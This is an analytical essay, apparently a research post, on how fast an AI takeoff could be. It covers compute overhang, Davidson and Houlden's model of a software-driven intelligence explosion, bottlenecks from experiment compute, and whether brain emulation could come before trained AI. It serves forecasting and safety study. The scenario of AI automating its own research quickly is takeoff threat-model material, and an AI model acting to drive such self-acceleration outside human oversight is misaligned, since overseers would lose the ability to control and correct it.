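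The number of copies that the world's chips can run is rising quickly. Li estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. At that pace, if software arrived two years later, the world's chips could run about 21 times as many agents. Li and Bye calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) that chips from about two years of production could run enough of today's best agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that needs less computing power.

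These chips are already in use, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output grows about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold. But a company can reassign its own chips without buying more. About half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025, equivalent to roughly 870,000 H100s, went to research and training. Even if each agent needed 8 to 16 chips, that half could run 54,000 to 109,000 agents, compared with 43 emulations.

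Every new model since ChatGPT has had an overhang of this kind, and none has caused a sudden takeoff. Each was only a little more capable than its predecessor, and customers soon used up the spare capacity. A jump would require a model that could do something decisive its predecessor couldn't, such as running a research programme without human help. So the 2010 argument has been right about gradual progress so far, but scarce hardware doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff for trained AI.

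### A model of the software loop

Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after AI could replace every researcher at an AI company. For each human, they assume 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Computing power stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software. Their equations are close relatives of Shulman's:

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β), where R = L^α·C^(1−α)

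S is the level of software, L the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments. Better software increases L proportionally. As in Jones's equation, λ allows for crowding and β for ideas becoming harder to find. α is the share of research that depends on labour, and a is a constant.

The outcome depends mainly on r = λα/β, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. It plays the same role as *a* in Shulman's model, after deductions for crowding and limited experiments, and the dividing line is again at 1. Davidson and Houlden start from a measurement and adjust it five times:

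| Adjustment | Value of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency of image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| Count better capabilities as well as cheaper training | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

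Only the first row is estimated directly from data on research effort, and the adjustments are large enough to change the answer. Without the doubling in the second row, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for savings in running costs alone, and get 1 to 2, but they don't apply the last three deductions to that range. Those deductions cut 4 to 1.2, and would cut this range to 0.3 to 0.6 if applied in the same proportion. The estimate for running costs is the closer comparison for emulations, because at first they could become cheaper to run but not more intelligent.

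Davidson and Houlden also assume an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8. Software had been doubling every three months in their units, so an eightfold speed-up would make it double every 11 days. With r at 1.2, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software nears its limits, which they put 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of AI progress. At the middle values, progress therefore speeds up slightly and later slows down.

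They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. The table compares their results with a simpler case, in which software keeps improving at the constant pace set by the first jump. In both, they assume that half of recent progress came from software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress.

| AI progress achieved | Davidson and Houlden's model | Constant pace after the first jump |
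|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 0% |

The widely quoted result is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year. The assumed initial speed-up gives almost exactly the same figure without any feedback. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down. Feedback makes a big difference only over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible. So someone who doubts that research returns are high enough for an explosion could still accept the 60% if they accept the initial speed-up.

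Davidson and Houlden found that allowing for the time to retrain models barely changed these results. They required training runs to become half as long whenever the pace of software progress doubled. But they also assumed that nobody pauses to understand a new model, check its safety or assess the legal risk. A developer that paused for three months after each new model could build at most four models a year.

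They call this a rough calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. By one estimate they cite, six years of progress could mean 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each considerably more capable and thinking four times faster. Most people would call that a fast takeoff, even if the progress took a year or two.

### Do experiments hold everything back?

An AI company that added a million automated researchers but had the same number of chips as before would have far less computing power per researcher. Critics of a software explosion think this would prevent most of the gain. Epoch AI explains that testing whether an algorithm still works at large scale takes a lot of computing power, which is why most computing at AI companies goes to experiments. Denain and Wu's figures also support this, although the spending outside final training runs also covers synthetic data and unreleased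 models.

Davidson and Houlden already include this limit. At their middle values, α is 0.5 and multiplying labour by 900 makes research only about 15 times faster. But in their formula, enough thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. Suppose instead that each project spends a fraction w of its time waiting for experiments, and that no amount of thought can shorten the wait. By Amdahl's law, research can then never go more than 1/w times faster, which is twice as fast if w is a half.

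The best evidence on this comes from interviews, cited by Davidson and Houlden, in which AI researchers estimated that a tenfold cut in computing would slow their progress by 40%. Davidson and Houlden's formula predicts about 50%. If w were a half, the same cut would slow research by about 80%, so such a severe bottleneck looks unlikely. But if w is 7.5%, Amdahl's law gives exactly 40% and still limits the speed-up to about 13 times. We therefore can't tell from the interviews whether the speed-up has no ceiling or a ceiling of about 13 times. With that ceiling, automating research would speed it up a lot at first, but adding more researchers wouldn't make it accelerate much further.

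Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power. If training becomes ten times more efficient, a company can test ten times as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Further improvements would keep raising the number of experiments those chips can run, at least for small models.

The most useful experiments may be nearly as large as the best models, though, and those models keep growing. Davidson and Houlden answer that more computing power has never allowed more of these experiments, because each has grown along with the budget. For example, a company that spends half as much on experiments as on its main run can afford 500 experiments that each cost a thousandth as much as that run, whether the run costs $1 million or $100 million. Progress continued anyway. But that shows only that a steady number of large experiments could support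 the historical pace, not that it could support a pace eight times as fast.

Data from 2026 measure how much AI researchers use AI, but not how much faster it makes their research. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at the prices customers pay. If use kept doubling every month for a year, it would grow about 4,000-fold, and nobody thinks research has sped up nearly that much.

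Measures of the results have moved much more slowly. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI had already made AI research several times faster, one might expect the score to rise faster over time, although each point needn't take the same amount of research. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. By that measure, the full automation that Davidson and Houlden assume had not arrived, though an organisation that studies AI does different work from a company that builds it.

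### Which comes first, AI or emulation?

If trained AI can automate research before anyone emulates a human brain, emulation won't start the intelligence explosion. The case for this order is strong because Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, while AI companies already run agents on a very large scale and are trying to automate their own research. Very capable AI could speed up emulation research, but the laboratory steps would still take at least six months and probably over a year, and AI would keep improving during that time.

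The first emulations would then have to compete with much cheaper AI. An AI model uses about 3,000 tokens to write a 2,000-word memo, which costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulated writer who needed five hours for the memo would finish in one hour at five times real time, but the chips would cost $40,000 for that hour, roughly 400,000 to 1.3 million times as much. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run at least 1,250 AI agents.

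Better software could narrow the gap. Engineers might train a small network to imitate an emulation, and it would probably reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour. To learn how the emulated person's thinking changes over years, the network would need records of years of emulated life, which are slow and expensive to produce.

A copy of a brain, even a cheap one, would inherit the brain's limitations, and Davidson and Houlden list several that designed software can avoid. A brain's synapses learn only from what happens nearby, while a training program can adjust the whole network at once. The brain also can't use the same weights in several places. It has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far too few to make the best use of a network that size. Davidson and Houlden estimate that human learning could become 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient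 before reaching any fundamental limit. Emulated people might still be valuable as individuals with their own memories and values, but an AI company wouldn't need them as research staff.

This case depends on AI progress continuing. If it stalled just short of automating research, emulation would have an advantage over any AI design, because human brains already do research. Governments might also ban the development of more capable AI while allowing work on emulation. Either situation would probably have to last decades for emulation to be developed, unless existing AI could do most of the scientific work. Even then, a ban would need to last at least a year, and emulations would still be expensive when they arrived.

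### What brain research could give to AI

A better argument for the importance of emulation is that research towards it could improve other kinds of AI, even if an emulation doesn't come first. Before researchers can emulate a brain, they have to work out how its synapses learn, and AI developers could use that knowledge straight away. A partial model of the cortex might be useless as a copy of a person but still contain a much better way of learning.

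The possible gain in learning efficiency is very large. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate that a human learns everything in a lifetime with about 10^24 operations, a ten-thousandth of their figure for training an AI that can automate research. If a company discovered how to make AI learn that efficiently, the machine that needed five months for the original training run could do the same amount of learning in about 23 minutes, provided the work could be divided finely enough. This would be a software breakthrough on existing hardware, the kind that makes the late case in the 2010 argument so sudden.

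The effect may be smaller for several reasons. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so the brain's efficiency may come as much from the design people are born with as from its learning rule. A rule that suits slow, densely connected cells may also run badly on chips that spend most of their time fetching data. And AI developers may find equally good methods before neuroscientists understand the brain's. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress, and on a rough estimate, spending another $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That average could include a small chance of a major discovery, but such a discovery would speed up trained AI years before anyone could run a human emulation.
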